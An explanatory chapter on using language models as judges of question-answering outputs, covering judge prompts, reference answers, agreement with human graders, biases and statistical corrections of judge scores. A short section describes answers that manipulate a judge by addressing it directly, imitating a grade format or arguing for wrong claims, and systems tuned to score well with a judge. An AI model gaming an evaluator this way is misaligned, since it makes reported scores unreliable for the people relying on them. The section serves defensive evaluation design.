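Unlike a trained matcher, which learns what counts as a match from graded examples, a model judge needs only written instructions, so researchers can change the grading standard by editing a prompt. The score depends on the wording of the prompt, the material the judge receives with the answer, and what the underlying model learned about the subject in training.

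### What a judge prompt contains

A typical judge prompt has four parts:

1. The task and the possible grades.
2. Rules for borderline cases, often with graded examples.
3. The question, the candidate answer and usually the reference answer.
4. The output format, such as a single letter.

A program reads the grade from the judge's reply and converts it to a number. Temperature controls how random the judge's output is, and researchers usually set it to 0 so that a second run gives nearly the same grades.

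Some judges give reasons as well as a grade. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on facts about which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Each question has at least two reference answers. The judge first identifies the exact fact requested (the date of birth, say, and not of baptism), then checks whether the candidate covers each reference answer, lists any contradictions, and derives the grade from these findings by a fixed rule. It returns the findings with the grade, so anyone who doubts the grade can see which step led to it.

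### Two prompts and six candidates

SimpleQA is an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, call its grading prompt the de facto standard for question answering. It defines three grades:

- *Correct*: the answer contains all the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it. Wording and word order don't matter.
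- *Incorrect*: the answer contradicts the reference, even if it does so tentatively.
- *Not attempted*: the important information is missing, but nothing contradicts the reference. "I don't know" is the simplest case.

The third grade, "not attempted", separates unanswered questions from wrong answers. Suppose a system gets 40 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and doesn't attempt the other 40. It is right on 40% of all questions but 67% of those it attempted. With only two grades, it would score the same as a system that got 40 right and answered the other 60 wrongly.

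Many LoCoMo evaluations use a much looser prompt with two grades. It includes the generous instruction that Wu and colleagues used, to accept an answer that "touches on the same topic" as the reference. For questions about time, common versions also require the answer to refer to the same date or time period as the reference.

The next table shows the grades that follow from a literal reading of each set of rules.

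| Candidate | SimpleQA | LoCoMo, topic rule only | LoCoMo, with time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "May 7, 2023" | correct | correct | correct |
| B: full sentence, right date | correct | correct | correct |
| C: "8 May 2023" | incorrect | correct | wrong |
| D: B plus an invented brother | correct | correct | correct |
| E: "either 7 May 2023 or 8 May 2023" | incorrect | correct | open |
| F: "Caroline did not go on 7 May 2023" | incorrect | correct | open |

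Every candidate passes under the topic rule alone, because all six are about the date of the visit. A sensible judge might still reject C and F, but only by applying a standard of its own. The time rule settles C but not E or F, which both mention the right date without giving it as the answer.

D passes under both prompts because the invented brother doesn't contradict the reference. In one of SimpleQA's examples, an answer is even marked correct with biographical details that the reference lacks.

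SimpleQA's rules allow hedging as long as the answer includes the reference and nothing incorrect, which leaves some doubt about E. One of its examples removes that doubt by marking as incorrect a reply that lists several possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's children. But a rule about hedging has to suit the dataset. SimpleQA's standard would be wrong for Pan and colleagues, whose judge gives full credit for naming both of Mother Teresa's reported birth dates.

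The SimpleQA prompt is inconsistent about incomplete answers. Under its rules, "May 2023" counts as not attempted because it lacks the day but doesn't contradict the reference. Yet one of the prompt's examples marks "Malia" as incorrect when the reference is "Malia and Sasha", which it doesn't contradict either. The prompt is also inconsistent about numbers. It requires a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference, so "115k" and "124k" match "120k" but "113k" doesn't. However, another example, meant to show that an answer may leave out the unit, accepts "1.75" for "1.73 m". Two judges could follow the prompt faithfully and still disagree on such answers.

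### Grading with and without a reference

A language model can also judge answers without a reference. For mathematics or public facts, it may be able to recall or work out the correct answer. It can't do this for Caroline's visit, which exists only in LoCoMo's conversations. Without those conversations or the reference, A and C are equally plausible.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much the reference helps. They began with answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can check these reliably. They measured agreement with that program by *Scott's pi*, which is kappa with a different formula for the agreement expected by chance:

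p_e = m² + (1 − m)²

Here m is the share of answers marked correct, averaged over the two graders. Qwen2.5-7B solved about half of the problems, so p_e is about 0.5. The last column uses this value to convert each pi into an approximate error rate.

| Grader | Parameters | Reference | Pi | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | yes | 0.97 | about 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | yes | 0.98 | about 1% |
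| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | no | 0.72 | about 14% |

A judge model that was given the reference answer made about a tenth as many errors as a judge nearly 400 times its size that was not. A judge with the reference only has to recognize that two expressions are equal, while a judge without it has to know whether the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues found that models verify answers on these benchmarks about as well as they produce them, so judging without a reference requires much the same ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

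They then tested two multiple-choice benchmarks whose answers are often in words: MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions. They removed the options and used the correct one as the reference. Two of the researchers graded about 800 answers per benchmark from four models. The analysis covers the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and to have only one correct answer.

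On both benchmarks, language models that were given the reference answer agreed with a human grader almost as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B came close. Models judging without the reference did worse, and more than 80% of the errors by DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong answers marked as correct. Three different models given the reference ranked the tested systems in nearly the same order.

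However, the human grades also depended on the reference, because many questions need expert knowledge. The graders compared each answer with the reference, using web searches and calculators where necessary. The test therefore measures how well a model reproduces a person's comparison, and a wrong reference would mislead both the model and the person. The choice of questions also favours matching, because questions with one correct answer are the easiest to grade this way. The selection removed many of the questions in law, psychology and history.

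The matching prompt also has gaps. It allows answers that are more specific than the reference or that add other correct answers. For numbers, it requires a relative error below 1%. A model that applied this rule literally would accept 2003 when the reference is 2023, because the 20-year difference is just under 1% of the mean of the two years. A capable model would probably not treat a year as a measurement, but a prompt for questions about dates should explicitly exclude years from the rule.

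A reference is much less useful when a question has many correct answers. If the task is to name an odd number and the reference is 7, comparing "13" with 7 doesn't show whether 13 is correct, but it is easy to check directly that 13 is odd. Similarly, in experiments at the company Hosho, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*) found that a reference helped judges on questions with a single answer but made them worse on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable.

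Giving the judge the original news article increased the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of this gain. A reference summary without the article did not help. The judge's *balanced accuracy* (the average of the share of faulty texts it flags and the share of sound ones it does not flag) was 0.552 with the reference summary and 0.565 with neither, where 0.5 is chance. This is likely because a good summary may select different facts from the reference, and the judge mistakes the difference for an error.

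Giving the judges the source itself helped much more. On a collection of texts with labelled errors, it raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The judges scored similarly even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a system replied that its passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge given only this reply flagged no errors in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged that one of them included a price range per square foot.

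Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% of the errors it had found with the full text. These measurements are more reliable than the theory behind the experiments, which borrows from the study of control systems. Only 32 of the 81 predictions that the researchers wrote down in advance met their targets.

### Agreement with people in 2026

In recent comparisons, agreement between language-model judges and people ranges from close to little better than chance. Pan and colleagues found some of the closest agreement. Three graduate students graded answers from four leading models as fully correct, partly correct or wrong, and the judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, gave 90% to 93% of the answers the same grade as the students. Kappa was between 0.815 and 0.877, and the judge ranked the four models in the same order as the students.

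In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and a linguist who speaks Igbo natively graded the same 1,238 answers about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Their grades agreed closely on the quality of the language but hardly at all on cultural accuracy.

The lowest figure for correctness comes from *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams, and three people and GPT-5.4 graded its answers to 43 questions. The grading covered two versions of the chatbot, both based on Llama 3.2 3B, one compressed and run on the researchers' own server and the other uncompressed and run by an outside provider.

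| Study and judge | What they graded | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol | coverage of the reference answers | 0.815 to 0.877 |
| Uzor and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash | language quality | 0.833 |
| | fit to the situation | 0.261 |
| | cultural accuracy | below 0.115 |
| Farinas and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | support in the source, compressed model | 0.400 |
| | support in the source, uncompressed model | 0.389 |
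| | correctness, compressed model | 0.144 |
| | correctness, uncompressed model | 0.463 |

The figures from Uzor and colleagues and from Farinas and colleagues are weighted kappas, which penalize large differences between two grades more than small ones.

The choice of judge can't explain most of this spread, because kappa varied widely for the same judge within a single study. The judge's task and the information it had seem to matter more. Pan and colleagues' judge compared answers with references under detailed rules. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, recognizing fluent language was much easier than judging cultural accuracy, which requires knowledge it largely lacked. When the model answered the same questions itself, the linguist rated only 26% of its explanations as fully correct.

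The judge, GPT-5.4, received the passages that the chatbot had retrieved. It can use these to check whether an answer is supported, but they may lack the information needed to check whether it is correct. For 4 of the 36 questions with an answer in the documents, the retrieved passages didn't contain that answer.

Human graders also disagreed more about correctness than about support in the source. For the compressed model, the average kappa between pairs of graders was 0.60 for correctness and 0.87 for support. A judge can't be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with each other. But the judge's 0.144 is far below 0.60, so human disagreement explains only part of the gap.

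Kappa also depends on the share of answers marked correct. If a judge and a person agree on 90% of answers and each marks half of them correct, kappa is 0.80. If each marks 90% correct, the same agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44, because more of it could be chance. With 43 questions, a few changed grades can also move kappa noticeably, although the difference between the two versions of the chatbot was large. The judge gave exactly the same correctness grade as the people to 18 answers from the compressed model and 30 from the uncompressed one.

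A judge can also rank answers much as a person does but give them higher grades. When Gemini and the linguist graded how well each answer fitted the situation, their grades had a rank correlation of 0.883 but matched only 22.1% of the time. Gemini's grades averaged 0.79 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2. Such a judge could help compare systems, but its average grade would be misleading as an absolute score. Only one person graded these answers, so some of the difference may reflect that person's strictness.

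Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement with people, because models can share the same mistakes. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether systems answered correctly or rightly declined to answer. Three judges agreed on 89.4% of decisions about answers and 92.3% of decisions about declining, but GPT-4o-mini's decisions matched people's only 84% of the time.

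### When the judge overrules the reference

A judge may not follow the reference it is given. Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for instance, they replaced Shere Khan with the actor Bing Russell. The judge then graded one sentence naming Shere Khan and another naming Bing Russell. A judge that follows the new reference should reject the first and accept the second.

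The researchers used the SimpleQA prompt and questions from four datasets. In *random swaps*, the new reference was another answer of the same type from the dataset. In *plausible swaps*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The table shows how often judges gave the right grade in the random-swap test on SciQ, a set of science questions. Half of the sentences match the reference, so guessing would score 50%.

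| Judge | Original references | Swapped references |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the swapped reference. It accepted only 14.0% of them, compared with 98.8% for GPT-5. Qwen-2.5-72B more often made the opposite mistake, accepting 77% of the answers that were true but contradicted the reference.

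Further tests suggest that the cause is the judges' own knowledge. When the new reference was the judge's own earlier answer, the swap made almost no difference to accuracy. Judges also followed references more closely on facts that change quickly than on facts that never change, presumably because they are less confident about recent events.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust and that the problem is a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their results support this only for some models. Qwen-2.5 got much worse with size, and the ordinary version of Qwen-3 got slightly worse. But Llama-3.1 improved from 44.2% at 8 billion parameters to 56.5% at 70 billion, and the thinking version of Qwen-3, which is trained to reason at length before it answers, improved from 58.3% to 85.2% with size. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, but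 some stronger models in the study were already largely robust.

Prompting an ordinary model, GPT-4o, to reason step by step increased its drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. In the cases the researchers inspected, the extra steps contained arguments that the reference was wrong. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points, which is still large.

Random swaps exaggerate the risk in ordinary grading, where few references are absurd. With plausible swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and GPT-5's from 99.4% to 98.1%. Real conflicts arise when a fact has changed since the dataset was created, when a dataset deliberately uses counterfactual answers, or when the reference is wrong. In this last case, a judge that ignores the reference may give the fairer grade. But if a judge sometimes ignores the reference, the average score mixes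 agreement with the dataset and agreement with the judge's own answers, and readers can't separate the two. This failure should be rare for private or invented facts such as Caroline's visit, because the judge has no prior answer that conflicts with the reference.

### Leniency and vague answers

In most of the 2026 comparisons with people, the model judges graded too generously. GPT-5.4 gave the compressed chatbot an average of 1.442 out of 2 for correctness, while the human graders gave it 1.240. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave higher average grades than the Igbo linguist on every criterion. Pan and colleagues' judge had detailed instructions but still overestimated the share of fully correct answers by 1.4 points on average.

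Judges can also be too strict. Those in *On the Tip of the Tongue* and *Revisiting NLI* leaned towards rejecting correct answers. The direction of the error depends on the prompt, the judge and the kind of answer, so researchers can't correct a judge's score by subtracting a fixed amount.

In an experiment in Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), a language model judge accepted vague wrong answers far more often than answers with specific errors. The team wrote deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions in its audit and had GPT-4o-mini grade them with the judge settings and prompts from published LoCoMo evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of the answers that stayed on the right topic but left out every specific detail. When answers contained a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, it rejected about 89% of them.

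In the running example, a vague answer might be "Caroline went to the support group and found it helpful". It touches on the same topic, as the prompt requires, but doesn't say when she went. Memory systems can easily produce such answers when they find the right conversation but not the relevant detail. The judge then scores a partial retrieval failure as a success.

The published percentage doesn't exactly match a single run over 1,540 answers, because 967 acceptances would be 62.79% and 968 would be 62.86%. It may be an average over several runs or be based on a different number of answers. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion, and Penfield Labs provides scripts for repeating the test.

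More importantly, the team chose these answers to exploit a weakness, so 62.81% isn't the false-acceptance rate for ordinary wrong answers. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, a judge with the same generous instruction gave the weakest memory system a score of only 9.87%. That judge must have rejected the great majority of the system's answers, so an answer doesn't usually pass just because it is on LoCoMo's general subject.

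A lenient judge distorts comparisons more when systems fail in different ways. Suppose two systems each answer 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts all of their correct answers. The first system's wrong answers are specific, and the judge accepts 11% of them, so its measured accuracy is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.11, or 64.4%. The second system's wrong answers are vague, and the judge accepts 63% of them, which raises its measured accuracy to 85.2%. The scores differ by more than 20 points even though the systems are equally accurate. Correcting both scores with one average error rate would leave most of that difference.

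A prompt that requires the specific fact, as SimpleQA's does, removes the explicit permission for vague answers, but whether the judge would then reject them still needs testing. Penfield Labs didn't repeat its experiment with a stricter prompt or a stronger judge, so it's unclear how much of the failure came from the wording and how much from GPT-4o-mini.

### Length, style and self-preference

F1 penalizes long answers, but judges often favour them. Lee and colleagues cite several studies that found this preference, along with preferences for well-formatted answers and for answers that express no uncertainty. The last preference could affect scores even on simple factual questions. "I think it was 7 May 2023" is correct under SimpleQA's rules, but a judge biased against hedging might mark it down.

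Much of the evidence on length bias comes from tasks in which the judge compares two open-ended answers or rates their overall quality, as in the study of long answers by Xian and colleagues. In these tasks, a longer answer can seem more thorough. Length should matter less when the judge only has to check a date, although a long answer may still contain a contradiction or mention the right date by accident. Researchers can test for this bias by adding neutral sentences to a sample of answers and counting how many grades change.

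Judges may also favor text from their own model or model family. Recent evidence on factual answers is weak but mostly reassuring. Farinas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers from seven models, including its own, and it ranked itself first. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B also ranked GPT-5.4 first, and both gave its answers higher scores than GPT-5.4 did. The study had only 43 questions, too few to confirm or rule out a preference for its own answers.

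In Pan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6-Sol overestimated the share of fully correct answers by 2.0 points for its own answers and by 0.9 to 1.5 points for those of three other models. This difference is consistent with self-preference, but it is very small. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference among their matchers. Using a judge from a different company than the tested systems is still an easy precaution.

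### Answers that manipulate the judge

Unlike F1, a model judge may respond to instructions or persuasion in the answer it scores. An answer could address the judge directly, imitate the format of a grade, or argue confidently for a wrong claim. Chandak and colleagues cite work in which systems that gave the same reply to every question got high win rates in automatic comparisons. They didn't test their own matchers against manipulation, vague answers, or lists of several possible answers.

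They mention early evidence that more capable models are harder to manipulate. They also suggest reporting a score that is harder to game, such as multiple-choice accuracy, alongside the judge's score, so that a system that does well only with the judge would look suspicious. Ordinary test answers are unlikely to contain deliberate tricks, but the risk grows when developers tune a system to score well with the judge.

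Testing the judge on a small set of answers that should never pass can reveal many of these problems before an evaluation begins. The set could include empty replies, one generic reply to every question, the question repeated back, a reply that is on topic but lacks the requested fact, and a list of every plausible answer. A judge that accepts a noticeable share of these needs a different prompt or a stronger model. For the running example, the set should also include E and F, because the usual LoCoMo prompt doesn't make clear how to grade them.

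## Human grading and how to check a metric against it

Answers written to fool a judge show how it can fail, but researchers need human grades for a sample of ordinary answers to measure how often it does. Graders who can search the web or read the source can accept correct answers that are missing from the reference list. Kamalloo and colleagues accepted hundreds of such answers when they regraded NQ-Open by hand. Graders can also notice that a question can be read two ways or that its reference answer is wrong.

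Graders lose most of these advantages if they see only the question, the reference and the candidate.

### A grading protocol

*EvalMem* (2026), a framework for finding out why memory systems give wrong answers, used a protocol that would suit most question-answering tests:

1. Draw answers at random from the output of all systems, and hide the name of the system, the dataset and the automatic grade.
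2. Write down the criteria. In this case, a paraphrase of the reference counted as correct. If a question had no answer in the conversation, only a refusal or a clear statement that the evidence was insufficient counted.
3. Have the graders practise on 30 answers that don't count towards the results.
4. Have two people grade each answer independently.
5. Ask a third person to settle disagreements.

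Hiding the system's name prevents graders from favouring one they expect to be good, though a distinctive writing style may still identify the system. Hiding the automatic grade matters too, because people who see it first may be inclined to agree with it. In *LazyMem*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three people check all 5,068 grades that a model judge gave to 13 memory systems. The graders could consult the full conversations, but they also saw the judge's decision, so the reported 93.5% agreement may be somewhat too high.

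The written criteria should specify how to grade foreseeable borderline cases, such as the invented brother in answer D. *EvalMem*'s judge disagreed with the human grades on 4 of 120 answers, and all four were borderline. They included long answers with the right value among outdated details, replies that hedged and then guessed, and dates in a different format from the reference.

Graders also need a way to report that a question is unclear or its reference wrong. Otherwise they have to mark such cases "correct" or "incorrect", and the results don't show the problem. Grading the reference answers blind too, as Kamalloo and colleagues did, helps to reveal wrong ones.

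### How often graders disagree

People agree almost perfectly when grading easy material. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had three people grade 1,200 answers to trivia questions. On average, a grader agreed with the majority vote 98.5% of the time. This slightly overstates how often graders agree with each other, because each grader's own vote counts toward the majority. If each grader is outvoted on 1.5% of answers, the three split on about 4.4%, and two picked at random agree on about 97%. That is still high, and the researchers used a single grader for the rest of the study.

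Kamalloo and colleagues' two graders disagreed on 13.6% of answers to real Google queries. These are often less precise than trivia questions, which their authors write to have one answer. Several kinds of question cause disagreement even among careful graders:

- **Ambiguous questions.** If Caroline went to the support group twice, "When did Caroline go?" has two correct answers, and a grader who knows of only one visit will reject the other date.
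- **Questions with a list as the answer.** If the reference names four hobbies and the candidate names three, one grader may accept the answer as essentially right and another may reject it as incomplete.
- **Time-dependent questions.** The answer to "Who holds the marathon record?" may have changed since someone stored the reference. One grader may judge by the date of the dataset and another by today's facts.

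Written rules can resolve many of these cases, for example by accepting any reasonable reading, scoring list items separately, and setting the date on which answers must be true. When two graders still disagree, a third can decide the final grade, but this doesn't make the disputed answer clear. Researchers should therefore report the level of agreement before disputes were settled.

### Errors in the reference answers

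Penfield Labs found errors that affect scoring in 99 of 1,540 LoCoMo reference answers, or 6.4%. One reference answer identifies a car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation says only "this beauty", and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. That name appears only in a search term that the dataset's makers used to find a stock photo, and memory systems never receive the search term. Another reference answer puts "last Saturday" on a Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

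Yu and colleagues independently found 19 wrong references among 314 LoCoMo questions, or 6.1%. Their questions come from two of the same conversations, so this checks only part of the dataset and is not evidence about other benchmarks. But the errors can spread. Penfield Labs points out that a successor, LoCoMo-Plus, includes all 1,540 questions unchanged. The LoCoMo-Plus developers tested their improved judging method only on the new questions.

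If the scorer enforces every reference, including the 99 wrong ones, a system that answers all 1,540 questions correctly gets credit for 1,441 of them, or 93.6%. A worse system can score higher by repeating the reference errors. Suppose a system correctly answers 95% of the 1,441 questions with correct references and gives the wrong reference answer to the other 99. Its true accuracy is 88.9%, but it scores 95.3%. This could happen if the system had seen the reference answers in training, or if it made the same mistakes with dates as the people who wrote the references.

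Published scores could exceed 93.6% if the judge accepts some answers that don't match a wrong reference. Small differences between systems can also still be meaningful despite the errors, since two systems that both answer a faulty question correctly lose the same credit. Still, researchers should correct or remove faulty questions and state which version of the dataset they used.

### Checking a judge against human grades

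In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) published enough detail to check a judge step by step. They tested models on questions about South Korean fire-safety law, using official replies from the National Fire Agency as references. GPT-4o judged its own answers, and two of the researchers also graded them with the relevant legal texts at hand. The two researchers agreed closely (kappa 0.88). The table shows the share of answers in each combination of grades.

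| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Several measures follow from these four numbers:

- *Agreement* is 61.2 + 27.1, or 88.3%.
- The chance agreement is 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or 0.553, so *kappa* is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.
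- *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, 61.2 / 72.0, or 0.85.
- *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, 27.1 / 28.0, or 0.968.

GPT-4o's accuracy was 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to human graders. This gap of nearly 10 points arose because the judge's errors were almost all in one direction. It rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted only 3% of the wrong ones. The 88.3% agreement between the judge and the graders doesn't show this gap, so sensitivity and specificity are more informative than agreement alone.

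Chae and colleagues suggest that the judge rejected correct answers partly because they gave more detail than a short official reply. One question was whether fire detectors are optional anywhere on a vehicle ramp open to the outside air. The official reply named one exemption that might apply and recommended asking the local fire station. GPT-4o listed all the exemptions in the technical standard, including some for bathrooms and factories. The human graders accepted this answer and the judge rejected it, but a stricter person might have rejected it too.

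The paper's example of a false acceptance is even less clear. The answer told a military unit to ask the fire authorities about an inspection date, while the official reply named the Ministry of National Defense. According to one passage, the human graders were right to mark the answer down for imprecision, but another passage describes the same advice as correct. Human grades are a better standard than the judge's, but they contain errors too.

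The same table works for F1, cosine similarity or any other score once a threshold turns it into "correct" or "incorrect". The threshold should come from one set of human-graded answers and the error rates from another. If both come from the same set, the score will look better than it is, because the threshold partly fits chance patterns in that sample.

### Correcting a judge's score

Once researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can use them to correct its score. In these terms, the earlier formula for measured accuracy, where p is the true share of correct answers, becomes

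observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that Rogan and Gladen published this classic formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. For the legal study, it gives (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1), or 72.0%. It has to give this result because the error rates come from the same answers.

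The formula is useful for a second system that nobody has graded by hand. If the judge scores that system at 70%, the estimate is (0.70 + 0.968 − 1) / 0.818, or about 82%.

The correction can lower a score as well as raise it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge overstates weak systems and understates strong ones, because a weak system gives more wrong answers that the judge can accept by mistake and a strong one gives more correct answers that it can reject. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overstates systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates those above it. For the strict legal judge, the threshold is about 18%, so it understates almost any useful system.

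The formula also widens differences between systems, because it divides them by 0.818. In the legal study, the judge gave GPT-4o 44.0% when it relied on retrieved documents and 59.0% when it received the right ones. The corrected scores are about 50% and 68%, so the gap grows from 15 points to 18.

### When error rates don't carry over

Applying the correction to a second system assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on its answers. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid on a different set of answers if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. But length, detail and hedging also affect verdicts. If the second system writes terse answers that resemble the references, the legal judge might reject 5% of its correct answers instead of 15%. The correction would then estimate its accuracy at 82% when the true figure is about 73%.

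The problem sometimes shows up as an impossible result. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 accepts 85% of a perfect system's answers. If it accepted 90% of another system's answers, the corrected accuracy would be 106%, so unless sampling error explained the excess, the borrowed error rates would be wrong for that system. Smaller mismatches give plausible results and go unnoticed.

The audit by Yu and colleagues shows how much the rates can vary. The table covers four memory systems that passed their memories to the same answering model. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers to 314 LoCoMo questions. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

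| System | Judge's score | Score after human correction | Correct answers rejected | As a share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoMemory | 68% | 72% | 13 | 6% |
| LazyMem (32B) | 69% | 75% | 18 | 8% |
| MemoryBank | 41% | 49% | 25 | 16% |
| LightMem | 47% | 58% | 36 | 20% |

Correcting one system's score with another system's error rates can make the score less accurate. Using LightMem's error rates to correct NanoMemory's score would give about 85%, which is 13 points too high, while the uncorrected score was only 4 points too low.

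The judge's typical mistakes suggest why the rates differ. It rejected "45 minutes" because the reference had "45 minutes each way", missed that "last week" meant the reference date, and overlooked a correct answer when the reply added that no exact date was given. A system whose stored memories keep phrases like "last week" will probably lose more correct answers than one that converts them to dates. The rates also depend on the dataset. On LoCoMo, 293 of the judge's 294 errors were false rejections, but on another benchmark, LongMemEval, it made 18 false rejections and 16 false acceptances.

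Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when researchers use one set of judge error rates to compare two models. The correction for those errors divides by J, a measure of the judge's quality equal to sensitivity + specificity − 1. On mathematics questions, one judge had a similar J for both models, 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, its J was 0.18 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen, and a comparison with shared error rates confidently favoured the wrong model.

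When J is small, a mismatch in error rates has a larger effect on the corrected score. If the wrong rates shift the formula's numerator by 2 points, the score changes by 2.4 points when J is 0.818, but by 11 points when J is 0.18. Researchers reusing error rates should grade some answers from each system and check that J is similar across them. Fiedler adds that finding no clear difference doesn't prove the rates are the same, because a small sample can easily miss a difference.

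Checking a metric against human grading is not yet routine. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to compare 65,704 pairs from different reviewers of scientific papers, then corrected the results using the classifier's error rates. Those rates came from 164 pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers. The paper calls applying the rates to pairs of human reviewers plausible but untested.

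### The limits of a small human sample

Human grades are expensive, so samples are often small. If people accept 72 of 100 randomly chosen answers, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many grades. The 96.7% agreement in *EvalMem* is based on 120 answers, so the true figure could plausibly be from 92% to 99%. Those answers come from seven memory systems, and about 17 answers per system is far too few to show whether the judge is equally reliable for each.

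Error rates are harder to estimate than agreement because each depends on only part of the sample. In a sample of 100 answers with the same proportion of wrong answers as the legal study, specificity would be calculated from the 28 wrong ones, and one more false acceptance would lower it by nearly 4 percentage points. Chae and colleagues don't state how many answers they graded, so the uncertainty of their rates is unknown.

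The uncertainty of a corrected score has three sources, which Lee and colleagues combine in one formula:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × t(1 − t)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here q is the judge's score on n answers, p the corrected accuracy, s the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct answers, and t the specificity measured on m₀ wrong ones. Suppose the legal study's rates came from 200 answers, 144 correct and 56 wrong, and the judge graded 2,000 answers from the second system. The three terms in the brackets are then about 0.00011, 0.00002 and 0.00059, and the estimate of 82% has a margin of 6.4 points.

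Most of this margin comes from the last term, the uncertainty in sensitivity. Even with an unlimited number of automatic grades, the margin would only shrink to 5.9 points. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that, in general, more automatic grades reduce only the first term. More human grades of correct answers would help most here, because the system is usually right. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot, with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, to decide how to divide the remaining grading between the two kinds.

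### Combining a few human grades with many automatic ones

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids borrowed error rates by grading a random sample of each system's own answers. It starts from the human score on that sample and uses the judge to correct for the luck of the draw. In a refined version called PPI++, which Fiedler compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the estimate is

human score on the sample + λ × (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on the sample)

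The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence.

Suppose people grade 200 of the second system's answers and accept 160, or 80%. The judge accepts 136 of the same 200, or 68%, including one that people rejected. It accepts 70% of 2,000 other answers, so the sample was apparently a little harder than average and the human score should go up slightly. The best λ here is about 0.55, which gives 80 + 0.55 × (70 − 68), or 81.1%.

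| Method | New human grades | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with the first system's error rates | 0 | 82% | ±6.4 points |
| Human grades alone | 200 | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 200 | 81% | ±4.1 points |

Combining the judge's 2,000 grades with the 200 human grades is about as informative as having 360 human grades alone. A judge that agreed less with people would add less, and one whose grades were unrelated to theirs would add nothing. The margin in the first row is too small because it doesn't account for the possibility that the borrowed error rates are wrong.

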